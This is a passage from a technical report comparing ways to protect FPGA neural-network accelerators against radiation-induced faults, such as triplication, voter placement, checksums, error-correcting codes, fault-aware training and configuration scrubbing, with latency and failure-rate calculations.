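| Lookup tables | 168,000 | 102,000 | 230,400 |
| Flip-flops | 315,000 | 150,000 | 460,800 |

Three of the largest cores would use 98% of the arithmetic blocks, before the designer adds voters or camera circuits. A chip that full is very hard to wire. *Space DPU* (Vidmar, Maillard and colleagues, 2021) describes another build of the same core that uses 704 arithmetic blocks and 261 block memories. Three copies of that build would need more of both than this chip has.

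Three small cores fit easily and together need fewer arithmetic blocks than the 562 in a single large one, but inference takes longer on a small core. Libano measured a latency of 10.97 ms for the InceptionV3 image classifier on a B1024 and 6.14 ms on a B4096. A smaller core also exposes less area to particles. In his neutron test, the B2304 was 20% less sensitive than the B4096, and the B1024 had a 14% lower rate of silent data corruption than the B2304. For a network that can tolerate the extra milliseconds, three small cores seem a better use of the chip than one large unprotected core.

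The 10.97 ms would probably rise with three cores running, because each would fetch its own weights and images from DRAM. Memory traffic would triple, and the latency bound would need new values for the memory delays. The copied circuits also use about three times as much power.

### Where to put the voters

With the closed-source DPU, a designer can vote only on the data that leave it. In an open design, voters can also go between the stages. In *On the Optimal Design of Triple Modular Redundancy Logic for SRAM-based FPGAs*, Lima Kastensmidt, Sterpone and colleagues (2007) tested how much voter placement matters. They used a digital filter made of multipliers, adders and registers, which does the same kind of arithmetic as a neural network. They flipped, one at a time, about 10% of the configuration bits that define each version of the filter.

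| Voters | Area (slices) | Clock | Flips that cause a wrong output | Estimated harmful bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triplication | 150 | 154 MHz | 97.10% | 51,700 |
| At the final output only | 476 | 154 MHz | 12.60% | 23,100 |
| Also after the registers | 498 | 153 MHz | 1.56% | 2,900 |
| Also after each multiplier-adder pair | 504 | 137 MHz | 0.98% | 1,900 |
| After every multiplier and every adder | 560 | 123 MHz | 4.03% | 7,200 |

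The last column multiplies each percentage by the number of bits that define the version, because a triplicated filter has more than three times as many bits that particles can hit. Triplication with voters only at the output barely halved the number of harmful bits, while the best version reduced it 27-fold.

No flip in a lookup table caused a wrong output in any triplicated version. The harmful flips affected the wiring, for example by joining a wire of one copy to a wire of another. Both copies can then be wrong at once, and their wrong values form the majority at the voter. Voters between the stages help because the two joined wires often lead to different voters, each of which receives only one wrong input.

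Each voter also needs wires from all three copies, which brings the copies closer together. This probably explains why the version with the most voters did worse than the one with voters after each pair. Voters also lengthen the signal path. The most robust filter had an 11% slower clock than the unprotected one, so the same number of cycles would take 12% longer.

Triplicated registers that feed back into themselves need a voter in the feedback loop. An accumulator, for example, adds each new product to its old value, so a copy with a wrong sum would stay wrong even after its logic has been repaired. With the voter, the register loads the majority value at the next clock cycle, which corrects the sum. Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues triplicate these voters as well, because a flipped bit can also break a voter.

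The filter ran on an old, small Spartan chip, so the best number of voters for an accelerator may differ. Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues chose the flips so that "common-mode errors were not possible", without defining the term. If they excluded flips that affect shared signals such as the clock, the benefit in operation would be smaller than in the table.

### Faults that reach every copy

Voting fails when all copies receive the same wrong data, as with the stuck bits in a shared AXI interconnect. A wrong weight in DRAM has the same effect if all three copies read it from the same address. Giving each copy its own set of weights solves this problem but triples the weight storage. Protecting a single set with an error-correcting code needs less storage.

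A fault in a shared input pin would also reach all three copies, so Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues give each copy its own input pins. The three results must eventually be combined into one braking command, and the circuit that combines them remains a single point of failure unless it is outside the FPGA and has its own protection.

Designers can prevent one upset from affecting two copies by placing the copies in separate regions with unused columns between them. In the filter experiment, Lima Kastensmidt and colleagues left at least ten empty columns between the filter and the fault-injection circuit so that a bit flip could not connect the two. If voters compare the copies' outputs, the copies can't be completely isolated, because the voters' wires have to cross the gap.

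Protecting a shared interconnect can add little area relative to the whole system. Wu, Rogenmoser and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Triple Modular Redundancy for Wide-Link, Low-Latency NoC Routers*, triplicated a router that passes data between parts of an AI chip. The area overhead was 7.04-fold for the router alone but only 16.8% for a complete tile with processors and memory, and the tile's clock did not slow down. In an FPGA, the wiring depends on configuration memory, so these overheads may be quite different.

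### Protecting only the sensitive parts

If full triplication doesn't fit, a designer can copy only the parts whose faults do the most harm. Libano, Wilson and colleagues did this in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs* (2019) for two small networks, one for classifying iris flowers and one for reading handwritten digits. They injected faults exhaustively to find the layers most likely to cause critical or tolerable errors, triplicated only those layers, and tested the result in a neutron beam. In one of the networks, this masked 40% of faults with 8% more hardware. Libano's dissertation reports no loss of speed.

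The amount of extra hardware depends on which layer is sensitive. According to the comparison in *Safe-NEureka*, protection increased lookup-table use by 6.7% for the digit network and 56.2% for the iris network, which also needed three times as many arithmetic blocks.

Masking 40% of faults is a modest gain for a safety function. If the protected parts cause a fraction $f$ of all failures, even perfect protection of them leaves a failure rate of

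$$\lambda' = (1-f)\,\lambda$$

If the same 40% applied to the DPU, its 19 FIT would fall to about 11. A tenfold reduction requires $f = 0.9$, and few networks are likely to concentrate 90% of their failures in a small part of the circuit. Full triplication reduces the risk of failure during a short journey far more than partial replication does, because it takes two faults to cause a failure instead of one fault in an unprotected layer.

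Researchers have also chosen units smaller than layers. *HarDNN* (2020) estimates the vulnerability of each feature map, the output of one channel in a layer, and finds that errors in some maps corrupt the result more often than in others. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) scores individual parameters by their influence on the network's answer and triplicates the most important ones. With one flipped bit per 10,000, this improved the reliability of the AlexNet classifier by over 60% at the same overhead as earlier methods. The method protects only stored values, so a broken wire or a crashed control circuit would be as harmful as before.

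Designers can also choose which individual bits to replicate. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the highest bit changes the value by 128 steps, and flipping the second highest changes it by 64. Storing these two bits three times and the other six once takes 12 bits per weight, compared with 24 for three full copies, and reduces the largest change from a single flip to 32 steps.

All these methods depend on how well the designer knows which parts are sensitive. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that the first fault-injection campaign has to be statistically accurate, and that the protected design needs a second campaign to confirm the result. Retraining the network may change which layers are sensitive, in which case the designer has to repeat both campaigns and build a new circuit.

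Another approach is to triplicate only the control circuits, which are small but where a fault can stop the whole system. In the Space DPU, Vidmar and colleagues triplicated the processor that controls the DPU accelerator but not the DPU itself. A scrubber corrected configuration upsets in the background. In a proton beam, 5.6% of the classifications by a normally trained ResNet-18 still differed from those without radiation. Nijsink and colleagues likewise triplicated only the control modules of their spiking network, to keep communication working during the neutron test.

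### Accelerators that switch between modes

In a DPU or a systolic array, a layer has no circuit of its own to triplicate. Several recent designs instead let neighbouring multipliers either work on different data or repeat each other's work, depending on how critical the current task is. The three most detailed ones are designs for dedicated chips:

| | FORTALESA | RedMulE-FT | Safe-NEureka |
|---|---|---|---|
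| Chip technology | 45 nm | 12 nm | 12 nm |
| Copies in protected mode | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra area | 12 to 23% | 25.2% | 15% |
| Cost in fast mode | Clock 7 to 25% slower | Clock unchanged | 5% lower throughput |
| Throughput in protected mode | Down to about a third | Half | 48% lower |
| Faults that still cause failure | None assumed with 3 copies | None in 1 million | 0.20 to 0.25% |

Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin (2025) built *FORTALESA* around a grid of 48×48 multiply-and-add units. With two copies, the array can detect a mismatch but doesn't know which value is right, so it either sets the differing bits to zero or averages the two sums. The averaging has a curious weakness. If the main unit's sum has an error $e$, the error shrinks to $e/2^n$ after $n$ cycles. But the second unit never corrects its own sum, so an error there enters the main unit and grows to

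$$\frac{2^n - 1}{2^n}\, e,$$

which soon equals the full error. Averaging thus removes errors from one unit and imports them from the other. That fits the test results, in which duplication cut the vulnerability of some layers almost by half. For three copies, Cherezova and colleagues assumed that voting corrects every fault, so their experiments don't measure how well it works.

*RedMulE-FT* (Wiese, Item and colleagues, 2025) pairs up the rows of a matrix multiplier and compares their results. Each weight goes to all rows at once, so a wrong weight would cause the same error in both rows of a pair and the comparison would miss it. Each unit therefore also checks a parity bit, which reveals any single flipped bit in the weight. Protecting only the data took 2.3% more area and reduced the share of faults that cause failures from 7.08% to 0.65%. Protecting the control circuits as well raised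 the extra area to 25.2%, and none of a million simulated faults caused a failure. By the rule of three, the true share for faults of this kind is below 0.0003% with 95% confidence. About one fault in eight forced the accelerator to repeat the whole multiplication, and Wiese and colleagues assumed that no further fault occurs during the repeat.

Safe-NEureka splits its grid in half. In protected mode, the second half runs one cycle behind the first, so that a brief disturbance doesn't hit both at the same point in the calculation. The controller takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator, so Safe-NEureka keeps three copies of it in both modes. The remaining wrong results came from faults in the voters and error-correction circuits.

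The fault coverage in the table may not carry over to FPGAs. The tests of RedMulE-FT and Safe-NEureka used brief faults in gates and registers, which disappear before the second attempt. A configuration upset persists, so the second attempt would usually fail too. Safe-NEureka repeats a calculation until both halves agree, so a lasting fault could make it repeat until a watchdog intervenes. Cherezova and colleagues simulated stuck bits in the multiplier grid, but not altered wiring. The area figures are also uncertain, because the switches that redirect data between units take little area on a custom chip but many lookup tables on an FPGA.

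An accelerator by Syed and colleagues, which *Safe-NEureka* includes in its comparison, does target an FPGA. It consists of three complete copies, built with hls4ml, that work on three different tasks or, in the fault-tolerant mode, on the same one. A third mode erases idle copies through partial reconfiguration to slow their ageing. The area overhead is more than 200%. Switching to the fault-tolerant mode raised the latency from 5.21 to 15.7 µs and the energy from 9.8 to 29.9 µJ, presumably because the three tasks then run one after another instead of in parallel.

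### A separate latency bound for each mode

A deadline analysis of the fast mode is worthless once the accelerator switches to the protected one. For FORTALESA, Cherezova and colleagues provide a formula for each mode. Let a layer have $P$ output pixels, $K$ output channels and $M$ multiplications per output value, and let the grid have $N \times N$ units. The numbers of cycles with one, two and three copies are

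$$L_1 = \left\lceil \frac{P}{N} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{K}{N} \right\rceil (M + 2N - 2)$$

$$L_2 = \left\lceil \frac{P}{N} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{2K}{N} \right\rceil \left(M + \frac{3N}{2} - 1\right)$$

$$L_3 = \left\lceil \frac{3P}{2N} \right\rceil \left\lceil \frac{2K}{N} \right\rceil \left(M + \frac{7N}{6} - 1\right)$$

The earlier example layer has $P = 3{,}136$, $K = 64$ and $M = 576$. The clock for this version is 357 MHz.

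| Copies | Cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88,440 | 0.25 ms |
| 2 | 128,106 | 0.36 ms |
| 3 | 185,514 | 0.52 ms |

Two copies take only 45% longer than one, because 64 channels don't fill a grid of 48 columns evenly and the fast mode leaves many units idle. For a layer with 48 channels, two copies would take almost twice as long as one. A designer therefore has to calculate the bound for each layer in the mode it will use and add up the results, rather than multiply the fast mode's bound by two or three. The formulas leave out time spent waiting for DRAM.

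Recovery needs its own term. Safe-NEureka goes back to the start of the current tile after a mismatch, which for a 3×3 layer with $C$ input channels takes

$$r = 330 + 300\left(\left\lceil \frac{C}{32} \right\rceil - 1\right) \text{ cycles.}$$

With 256 channels, $r$ is 2,430 cycles, or 4.9 µs at 500 MHz. One such layer took 21.4 µs in fast mode and 38.9 µs in protected mode. Adding $r$ to the protected-mode time gives a bound of 43.8 µs with one fault. RedMulE-FT restarts the whole job after a fault. Its protected mode takes twice as long as its fast mode, and a fault near the end doubles that time, so the bound is about four times the fast-mode time plus the time to restart the accelerator. Both bounds hold only for a stated number of faults.

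The effect is larger when several networks share the hardware. If SqueezeNet, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each have one of the three small DPU cores that Aromolo and colleagues tested, SqueezeNet responds within 51.7 ms. If all three cores run the same network for protection, the networks have to queue as if there were only one core, and SqueezeNet's response-time bound rises to about 359 ms with first-come, first-served scheduling. A system that switches to protected mode only when it detects signs of a fault would be slowest when a fault may be present, so its deadlines have to hold in protected mode.

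### Copies that differ

Identical copies of the accelerator repeat all of the network's wrong predictions. Designers can use different networks instead, as Biondi and colleagues suggest, or save area by giving the second copy a simpler number format.

A copy of the network that uses fewer bits per number needs smaller circuits. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) refers to one such method, duplication with comparison at reduced precision. The two outputs differ slightly even without a fault, so the comparator must accept differences up to $\delta$, the largest rounding error of the simpler copy. A fault that changes the main output by less than $2\delta$ can then go undetected, because the rounding error may partly cancel it. This is acceptable if such small errors never change which objects the detector reports. The copies also store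 their weights differently, so a stuck bit on a shared bus would probably affect them in different ways, making the fault easier to detect. But both copies were trained on the same images, so they would make mistakes on most of the same scenes.

Different networks offer more protection against misjudgements, but nobody can simply assume that their errors are independent. If each of two networks misses a fraction $p$ of pedestrians and their misses have a correlation $\rho$, both miss the same pedestrian with probability

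$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

With $p = 5\%$, two independent networks would both miss 0.25% of pedestrians. A correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ raises this to 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. Some correlation seems almost certain, because darkness, fog and parked cars hide a pedestrian from any network that uses the same camera. The accelerators above all repeat the same calculation in their protected modes, so their results provide no evidence about $\rho$. A designer has to measure it by running both networks on the same images and counting the pedestrians that both miss. The images must include enough difficult scenes to make the count meaningful.

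Using different networks also makes voting harder. Their bounding boxes for the same pedestrian never match bit for bit, so software has to determine which boxes refer to the same object and what to do if only one network detects it. Braking when either network detects a pedestrian reduces misses but causes more needless stops, while braking only when both do reduces needless stops but causes more misses. The comparison also has to wait for the slower network, so that network's execution-time bound determines the pair's response time.

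## Protection that costs less than replication

Triplicating a circuit protects it whatever it computes. But an accelerator mostly multiplies matrices, and checking a matrix product takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. Other methods protect only the stored weights, or prepare the network to tolerate wrong values. All these methods save area by covering fewer kinds of faults.

### Checking a matrix product with sums

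A convolutional layer amounts to one large multiplication of an input matrix by a weight matrix. Libano builds on a check for such products that Huang and Abraham published in 1984, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. The accelerator adds a row to the first matrix with the sum of each column, and a column to the second matrix with the sum of each row. The product then contains its own row and column sums:

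$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\\4&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6&11\\7&8&15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22&41\\43&50&93\\62&72&134\end{pmatrix}$$

The network needs only the four numbers at the top left. Suppose a fault flips one bit and turns 43 into 47. The second row now adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the first column to 66 instead of 62. The error must be where that row and column cross, and subtracting the difference of 4 corrects it.

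Libano's "Light ABFT" calculates only the number at the bottom right. If $A$ and $B$ are the original matrices and $C$ is their product, changing the order of summation gives

$$\sum_{x,y} C_{xy} = \sum_z \left(\sum_x A_{xz}\right)\left(\sum_y B_{zy}\right)$$

In the example, the right side is $4 \cdot 11 + 6 \cdot 15 = 134$. With the fault, the four elements add up to 138. The mismatch reveals an error but not its position.

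For a 32×32 systolic array, which has 1,024 multipliers and as many adders, the full method needs 65 more multipliers and 195 more adders. Light ABFT needs one more multiplier and 99 more adders. Libano estimates that Light ABFT adds less than 1% to the area for most array sizes, but this estimate is based on the size of adders and multipliers on a 45 nm custom chip. FPGAs usually build adders from lookup tables, so the overhead in lookup tables could be several times higher. The checker works while the array computes, so it should add only the few cycles needed to complete the last sum and compare.

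### Why detection is usually enough

Libano flipped configuration bits in a 4×4 array of multipliers more than 618,000 times. Only 27% of the faulty matrix products had a single wrong element. In 70%, the errors lay along one row or column, because each multiplier contributes to a whole row or column of results.

Row and column sums can sometimes correct a whole row or column, since a wrong column puts only one error in each row. But the altered circuit would corrupt the next matrix product too. In over 90% of the harmful injections, all ten test products showed the same type of error pattern. The accelerator would have to correct every product until the configuration was repaired, and an alarm is enough to start that repair.

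After adding Light ABFT, Libano injected another 623,000 faults and measured a detection rate of 97.4%. He attributes the misses to faults in the array's interface, its control signals and the checker. Duplication does not necessarily do better, and he cites a duplicated digital filter with a detection rate of at most 96.1%. False alarms, in which a fault hits the checker but the product is correct, had a probability of 2.39%. They should be rarer in larger arrays, where the checker is a smaller part of the circuit.

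*Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) argues that checksums may exceed the latency budget on FPGA SoCs, and that detection alone neither prevents silent data corruption nor restores correct operation. Latency seems less of a problem when dedicated adders compute the checksums in parallel. A system that waits for the check can withhold a result that fails it and switch to its backup controller, but the system still needs to be repaired.

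### What a checksum misses

Errors of +4 and −4 in two elements leave the total at 134, so Light ABFT misses them. A checksum also misses data that were already wrong when it was calculated. If the weight 5 becomes 7 in DRAM before the checker adds up the weights, both sides of the comparison use 7 and agree. Calculating the weight sums before deployment catches this error, because the elements would then add up to 142 against an expected 134. Control faults are harder to catch. If the accelerator fetches another layer's weights and multiplies them correctly, sums calculated from those weights will match the output.

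The check also has to come before the activation function, because that function can change the sum. For example, 3 and −2 add up to 1, but replacing the negative value with zero changes the sum to 3. The circuits for activation functions, pooling and rounding therefore need separate protection. The closed-source DPU rounds its results to 8 bits before writing them out, so software cannot apply an exact checksum from outside.

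Integer sums are exact if the adders are wide enough. Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, so the two sides of the check differ slightly even without a fault, and the checker needs a threshold. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high misses real errors. Libano suggests measuring the differences on many fault-free inputs before choosing the threshold.

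*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) reduces the rounding problem by accumulating checksums in double precision while the accelerator computes with 16-bit numbers. This added 4.55% area and 1.53% power. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) uses a number format that allows integer checks. Detection stayed above 98% with an average performance overhead of 3.55%, compared with 20 to 132% for duplication. Both results are for custom chips.

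### Error-correcting codes for stored data

An error-correcting code protects numbers while they sit in memory. Each check bit records whether a particular selection of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. After a flip, the combination of check bits that no longer match identifies the flipped bit. To correct one error in $k$ data bits, a code needs $r$ check bits such that

$$2^r \ge k + r + 1$$

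Adding one more check bit to a Hamming code lets it detect, but not correct, two errors. With that bit included, a 64-bit word needs eight check bits, or 12.5% more memory. An 8-bit weight encoded on its own would need five, or 62.5% more, so encoding eight weights together takes much less memory. The decoder adds a fixed delay to each read, which a pipelined design can largely hide.

Such a code corrects any single bit flip in a word, but three or more flips can escape detection or lead to a wrong correction. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated particle strikes on 8-bit weights, with a third of the strikes flipping several adjacent bits. When the network's error was allowed to grow by 5%, the code let it run 1.62 times as long before its weights needed reloading. When the error was allowed to grow by 50%, the network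 ran only 1.07 times as long, presumably because many words had by then collected more flips than the code could correct.

Ma and Bloom's own method extended the time by factors of 2.04 and 1.96 without storing extra copies. They train the network so that each row of weights follows a smooth pattern, and at run time software replaces values that deviate strongly from it. Their simulation puts the code at a disadvantage, because many real memories store neighbouring bits in different words. It also simulates faults only in stored weights and biases, not in circuits or activations.

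Check bits computed only from the data can't reveal that the accelerator has read the wrong word, however strong the code. If a bit flip hits the weight-address register that Souvatzoglou and colleagues found to be critical, the accelerator reads the wrong weights with valid check bits. Computing the check bits from the address as well as the data would expose many of these errors.

### Limits on activation values

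Activation limits replace implausibly large values with a normal maximum. *Safe-NEureka* describes two such methods, FT-ClipAct and Ranger. Ranger records the usual range of values in selected layers before deployment and clips any value outside it at run time. In hardware, this needs little more than a comparator per output and adds a fixed delay of perhaps one cycle.

Limiting activation values helps most with floating-point numbers, where a single bit flip can produce an enormous value. An 8-bit activation cannot exceed 127 quantisation steps, so a limit at the top of that range changes nothing. In either format, a limit does not catch wrong values within the normal range, and it does not help when a stalled control circuit produces no value.

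Ma and Bloom warn that limits mainly help classifiers and can harm networks that estimate a quantity. A classifier only needs the correct class to score highest, while an estimate of distance depends on the exact size of the values. An object detector both classifies a pedestrian and estimates the position of the box around it, so a designer should measure the error in box positions as well as in labels.

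### Training with simulated faults

Fault-aware training exposes the network to faults before deployment. In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) tested it on FINN networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. During training, they randomly replaced whole channels with a constant, as a faulty processing element might. The method worked best when they did this in one layer at a time.

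They then tested every channel in every layer at each value it could be stuck at. With ordinary training, their one-bit network had an accuracy of 84.57% without faults and 50.83% with the worst stuck channel. Fault-aware training raised these figures to 85.07% and 81.26%, with no extra hardware or inference time. To keep the worst-case error of a two-bit network at 13.84% through selective triplication, a designer would have to triplicate 278 channels after ordinary training but only two after fault-aware training.

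The simulated faults have to resemble the real ones. Channel dropout, a common training method, randomly sets whole channels to zero, but a fault in the buffer between two FINN layers can spoil one pixel in all channels instead of one channel. The table gives the worst-case accuracy of a network with one-bit weights and two-bit activations.

| Training | Worst stuck channel | Worst stuck pixel |
|---|---|---|
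| Ordinary | 64.41% | 64.93% |
| Channel dropout | 85.07% | 82.48% |
| Fault-aware, matched to the fault | 84.78% | 86.55% |

Dropout works just as well for stuck channels but clearly worse for stuck pixels. A mismatch between training and test faults mattered less in Ma and Bloom's simulation. They trained with blocks of zeros and reversed signs, tested with bit flips, and found a difference of only about 3.3% from training with matched faults. However, all the faults were in stored parameters, so the result may not extend to altered circuits.

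The tests with one stuck channel may also be too mild for a folded accelerator. If 32 processing elements compute 512 channels, each element computes 16 of them, and a fault in one element could corrupt all 16.

Fault-aware training does not protect against crashes. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) simulates faults only in the data path and assumes that hardware protects the control path.

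### Smaller numbers and fewer weights

Quantisation, which designers use mainly to save area, affects fault sensitivity in two ways. A smaller circuit has fewer bits for particles to hit, but each remaining bit may matter more to the answer. If $s$ is the factor by which output errors change and $h$ is the factor by which the share of misclassifications among them changes, the rate of misclassifications caused by faults changes by

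$$s \cdot h$$

Libano tested three versions of a small digit-reading network in a neutron beam. In a separate study, *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability* (2020), Libano, Wilson and colleagues injected about 11 million configuration faults into two versions of such a network, one with binary weights in its convolutional layers. The last column gives the approximate product of the two factors for each version.

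| Version | Output errors | Share that change the digit | Relative rate of misclassifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam: 32-bit floating point | 1 | 7% | 1 |
| Beam: 16-bit floating point | 0.78 | 18% | 2.0 |
| Beam: 8-bit integer | 0.28 | 15% | 0.6 |
| Injection: 8-bit integer | 1 | 26% | 1 |
| Injection: binary convolutions | 0.61 | 38% | 0.9 |

Moving from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers reduced both kinds of error without a loss of accuracy. The 16-bit version produced fewer output errors but about twice as many misclassifications. Libano attributes the misclassifications to the larger share of bits that hold the sign or exponent, where a flip does the most damage. Binary convolutions barely reduced misclassifications from faults and lowered the network's accuracy without radiation from 93% to 88%, so binary weights seem a poor choice for this network at ground level.

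Libano also reports that the 8-bit version completed over six times as many runs between failures as the 32-bit one. Part of this gain comes from its higher speed, which does not help at a fixed frame rate because configuration bits can also flip between frames. The remaining gain is the reduction in output errors, which is about 3.6-fold.

The same correction reverses another of his conclusions. A fully parallel version of the network was 133 times as sensitive to neutrons as a small version but over 1,000 times as fast, so it completed over seven times as many runs between failures. If both processed 30 images per second, the parallel version would fail about 133 times as often.

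Narrow integers also make it harder to guess which bits need protection. Ma and Bloom cite work on quantised networks in which an error in a higher bit often did less damage than one in a lower bit, because later layers masked the larger error. A designer who protects only the top bits of each weight should first confirm by fault injection that those bits are the most sensitive.

The evidence on pruning is thinner. Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators*, asked whether pruning and quantisation work against safety. *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning* (2024) reports that pruned and protected networks ran up to 24% faster than networks that were only protected. This speedup doesn't show how sensitive the remaining circuit is to faults. If pruning halves the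 number of exposed bits, the failure rate falls unless the harmful fraction of the remaining bits at least doubles.

### Are neural networks inherently fault-tolerant?

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) describe neural networks in *Special Session* as inherently fault-tolerant, because activation functions, pooling and the ranking of scores absorb small errors. They add that this doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate hardware faults, since accuracy varies greatly with the location of the fault.

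The claim holds reasonably well for stored weights but not for altered circuits. In the tests by Buccellato and colleagues, about half of the weight flips changed no label, but only 2% of the configuration flips that reached the DPU's output left the labels unchanged. The circuit, rather than the network, masked most configuration flips before they reached the output.

Libano simulated lasting circuit faults in two networks by inserting the same error pattern into every matrix product from a chosen layer onwards. When the pattern covered a full row or column, the image classifier VGG16 misclassified its input every time, even on a 256×256 array. Smaller arrays did worse because they reuse each multiplier more often. A 4×4 array needs 262,144 steps to multiply two 256×256 matrices, and a faulty multiplier takes part in all of them. The inserted errors were random, so a real fault that changes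 only low-order bits might do less harm.

The effect of a fault also depends on its type. *On the Resilience of RTL NN Accelerators* (Salami, Unsal and Cristal, 2018) simulated register faults in an accelerator with 16-bit numbers. Bits stuck at 1 caused more wrong answers than bits stuck at 0, because the data contained on average 6.5 times as many zeros as ones. A test that only sets values to zero will therefore make a network look too robust. Bit flips that lasted one cycle did less harm than either kind of stuck bit.

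Control circuits lack this tolerance. In the flip-flop simulation by Souvatzoglou and colleagues, 2.25% of the flips crashed the accelerator, including some in layers that had not yet started running.

### Choosing a method

The checksum costs below are for a 32×32 array. Where no measurement is given, the entries describe the mechanism.

| Method | Fault coverage | Added area | Added latency | Constant latency? | Retraining? | Accelerator source? |
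|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and column checksums | Detects most wrong products, corrects single elements | 65 multipliers, 195 adders | A few cycles | Until it corrects an error | No | Yes |
| Light ABFT | Detected 97.4% of faults in a 4×4 array | 1 multiplier, 99 adders | A few cycles | Until an alarm | No | Yes |
| Error-correcting code | Corrects one flip per stored word, detects two | 12.5% more memory, plus encoder and decoder | Fixed delay per read | Yes, for corrected errors | No | Usually |
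| Activation limits | Values outside the normal range | Comparators | About one cycle | Yes | Usually not | Not if the accelerator supports them |
| Fault-aware training | Reduces harm from the simulated faults, detects none | None | None | Yes | Yes | No, but the fault model must fit the circuit |

A designer with an open accelerator can combine Light ABFT with error-correcting codes, because the two cover different faults. With the DPU, the only options in the table are fault-aware training and any limits that AMD's tools support. Neither signals an error, so detecting silent data corruption would still require a second core or some other check on the output.

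Control logic always needs separate protection. A watchdog catches only stalls, while triplicating the control circuits also protects against faults that would let the accelerator finish on time but with the wrong weights. The overhead of triplication depends on the size of the array. Wiese and colleagues attribute the high overhead of control protection in RedMulE-FT to the small number of multipliers in their version and expect a much lower relative overhead in larger ones.

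## Repairing a faulty accelerator before the deadline

A checksum can stop one wrong result, but if a flipped configuration bit caused it, the next inference will probably fail too. The system has to rewrite the configuration, return the accelerator to a valid state and compute a new result. For the road-watching detector, all of this has to happen within 33.3 ms, or a fallback has to take over in the meantime.

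### Scrubbing

Scrubbing means repeatedly checking or rewriting configuration memory while the FPGA keeps running. A blind scrubber rewrites the memory at intervals without checking for errors. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) describes a common version for spacecraft, which copies the original configuration from a radiation-hardened memory outside the FPGA. This method is simple and repairs any number of upsets. But *A Survey of FPGA-Based Robotic Computing* (2020) warns that the extra writes can introduce errors into the configuration.

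A readback scrubber reads the FPGA's configuration memory and rewrites only the frames (the smallest addressable blocks) that contain errors. According to *Improving FPGA resilience through Partial Dynamic Reconfiguration* (2016), AMD's check bits can correct one flipped bit per frame and detect two.

Both kinds of scrubber repair an upset only when they reach the affected frame, so an upset in a frame the scrubber has just passed lasts for almost a full pass. *Input-Output Logic based Fault-Tolerant Design Technique for SRAM-based FPGAs* (2013) notes that the length of a pass depends on the configuration port's clock and the amount of data. The ZCU102's chip has about 143 million configuration bits, so one pass would take 22 ms at an assumed 32 bits per cycle and 200 MHz. Antunes and Podobas mention scrubbers that cover only part of the memory, which shortens the pass.

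AMD supplies a readback scrubber, the Soft Error Mitigation controller, which designers place in the FPGA fabric. AMD's *Solution Latency* (2025) divides the controller's work into detecting a flipped bit, correcting it, and classifying it as essential or not. The table compares the controller's times with those for reloading part or all of an FPGA.

| Step | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an upset | 13 ms | Kintex UltraScale KU040 |
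| Detect an upset | 25 ms | Kintex-7 |
| Correct a frame | 0.044 ms | UltraScale+ |
| Classify the error | 0.154 ms | UltraScale+ |
| Start the controller after a full reload | 198 ms | The ZCU102's chip |
| Reload a small accelerator | 10.51 ms | ZCU102 |
| Reload the whole FPGA | About 15 s | ZCU102 |

AMD's *Error Correction Latency* (2026) gives the correction time, *Error Classification Latency* (2026) the classification time and *Start Up Latency* the start-up time. Cora and colleagues report the detection and reload times. The controller can correct up to four flipped bits in a frame if they are suitably placed. It takes only 0.022 ms to recognise an error it can't correct, but then the system has to reload the configuration some other way.

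Detection takes more than 50 times as long as correction and classification together, so a faster correction circuit would hardly shorten the outage.

Integration can add further delays. When a Zynq UltraScale+ chip boots, its processors control access to configuration memory, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Considerations* (2025) explains that software has to hand this access to the controller. Partial reconfiguration may need the same port. Cora and colleagues had to build an arbiter to use the controller and partial reconfiguration in one design, and a repair could have to wait for the port.

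The scrubber can also fail. AMD's *Systems* describes an older version of the controller with a heartbeat signal that pulses while readback is running. If the pulses stop or become irregular, a supervisor should assume the scrubber is faulty.

### Repair behind a majority vote

With three voting copies, the system can keep working while it repairs one of them. The repair only has to finish before a second copy fails.

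Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate of one working copy. Let $\mu$ be the repair rate, which is one divided by the mean time to detect a failure and restore the copy. Assume that copies fail independently, that the voter never fails and that both rates are constant. If $T_3$ is the expected time to system failure with three working copies and $T_2$ the expected time with two, then

$$T_3 = \frac{1}{3\lambda} + T_2, \qquad T_2 = \frac{1}{2\lambda + \mu} + \frac{\mu}{2\lambda + \mu}\,T_3$$

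The second equation holds because a system with two working copies either loses another one, at rate $2\lambda$, or regains the third, at rate $\mu$. Solving for $T_3$ gives the mean time to failure:

$$T_3 = \frac{5\lambda + \mu}{6\lambda^2}$$

Without repair, $\mu$ is zero and the result is $5/(6\lambda)$, as before.

The rate $\lambda$ counts failures, not upsets. According to AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements*, about 5% of upsets cause a functional error in a typical design, and never more than 10%. The ZCU102's chip should have about 340 configuration upsets per billion hours at sea level, so these percentages imply 17 to 34 FIT. The earlier DPU estimates of 19 FIT from fault injection and 32 FIT from the neutron beam both fall within this range.

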